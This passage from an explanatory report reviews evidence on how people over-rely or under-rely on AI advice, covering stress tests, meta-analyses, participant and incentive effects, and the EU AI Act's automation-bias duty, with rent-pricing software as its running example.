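A test can also track how people respond when a reliable model becomes unreliable. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (November 2026), Liu calls this a stress test and applies the idea to data from five earlier studies. In one, 100 people chose moves in 30 chess positions with an AI's help. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after the 20th position.

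| Positions | Share of good final moves in this group |
|---|---|
| 11–20, before the drop | 0.696 |
| 21–25 | 0.208 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 |

Performance fell to about the level of the advice and then recovered only slightly. The two later figures were 30 and 47 per cent of the first, or about 39 per cent on average. Of the 48 people who had done well enough at the start for a fair comparison, about four got back to 90 per cent of their own earlier level by the end. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the advice caused the decline.

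The experiment's distribution shift was harsher than most, and people had only ten positions in which to adapt. The advice changed while the task stayed the same, so they could not have detected the change from the positions alone. A letting agent who sees a floor area of 250 square metres has at least one clue that the model may not fit.

Liu's other analyses show why a test should include both first answers and familiar cases. In a trip-planning study, between 21 and 72 per cent of final answers were right when the AI was wrong, depending on the version of the task. Most of this difference was already there in people's first answers, and the effect of task complexity was no longer significant once Liu accounted for them. In a study of judgements about art, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A display that only makes people rely on the model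 less could therefore score well if the test used only OOD cases.

### Whether a good rule carries over to new topics

An agency might hope to learn from one test how much weight to give the software and then apply that everywhere. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, published in July 2026, tested a statistical version of this idea. They combined forecasts from people and from a language model with the formula

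combined forecast = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × model forecast

They chose the three β values using all topics except one, then tested the formula on the remaining topic. For comparison, they also chose the values using other cases from that topic.

For some topics, using values from other topics made almost no difference. For survey experiments on how framing affects opinions, the average squared error (in thousandths) was 12.3 with values from other topics and 12.0 with values from the same topic. But for experiments on attitudes to immigration, using values from other topics raised the error from 0.5 to 2.9. Occasionally it lowered the error, perhaps because those values came from more data.

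Analysts could not reliably predict where the formula for combining human and model forecasts would fail. Byun and Wilder compared how closely the two kinds of forecast moved together in old and new topics, which analysts can check without knowing any outcomes. Large changes in this relationship sometimes coincided with failure on one set of forecasts, but not consistently on the other. Because the study used a formula, it does not show how people would have weighed the forecasts. But if even a fitted formula can fail on a new topic, designers have little reason to assume that users' habits will transfer.

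### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

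The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. In one experiment they describe, the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy produced both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
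| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. But in these experiments one side was better on average across the whole task, so the result may not mean that people will correct a model on OOD cases whenever their own judgment is better. A letting agent may be worse than the software at assessing nine flats and better at assessing a tenth, and she has to recognise the tenth to know when to rely on her own judgment.

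Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. This fits the mixed results for individual displays, but an average over very different tasks can hide a display that works well in one of them.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep adding new studies. Their findings, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers, are similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

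This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of their decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers. Neither analysis reports separate averages for familiar and OOD cases, and the newer one excludes simple predictive models such as the rent software.

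### Who takes the test and what they stand to lose

Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. In about 45 per cent of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies only simulated the AI.

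Professionals may respond to AI advice differently from non-experts. In the art study that Liu re-analysed, non-experts' share of right answers fell from 51 to 34 per cent after they saw wrong advice from the AI. In a similar dermatology study, whose participants averaged 15 years of experience, the share fell from 51 to 44 per cent. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent in the art study. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a test on crowdworkers could overstate experts' over-reliance and miss their under-reliance. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did.

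Low stakes can themselves cause over-reliance. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who wants the best result for the least effort should accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort) / (value of a right answer over a wrong one)

Suppose a participant earns 6 pence more for a right answer than for a wrong one, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. Accepting the AI's answer then makes sense even if the participant would be up to 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If a right answer earned 60 pence more, accepting would make sense only if the participant's advantage were less than 2 points. A designer who pays testers a few pence per case may therefore see more over-reliance than would occur at work, where a mistake could lose the agency a tenant.

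Holstein and colleagues also tested pay schemes with 180 people who classified distorted images. A bonus for solving a case alone, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance and improved results. A flat bonus on every case encouraged some participants to pursue the bonus even when this made them less accurate. Because the targeted bonus depends on the AI's confidence, it could fail on out-of-distribution cases where that confidence stays high.

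The best testers are the people who will use the software, tested under rewards and time limits like those of the job. If only a few are available, the designer can use crowdworkers to discard weak displays and save these users for the final comparison.

### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. In the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

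These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). It also lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

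Making people aware of a bias may not change their decisions. In another of the studies that Liu re-analysed, people who had misjudged their own performance judged it more accurately after a tutorial, but participants did no better when the AI's advice was wrong. A provider could therefore meet a duty to inform overseers and still have a display that fails on out-of-distribution cases. Finding that failure would require testing the overseers' decisions.

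*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that sells the rent software can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the agency decides how many flats an agent has to price in a morning.
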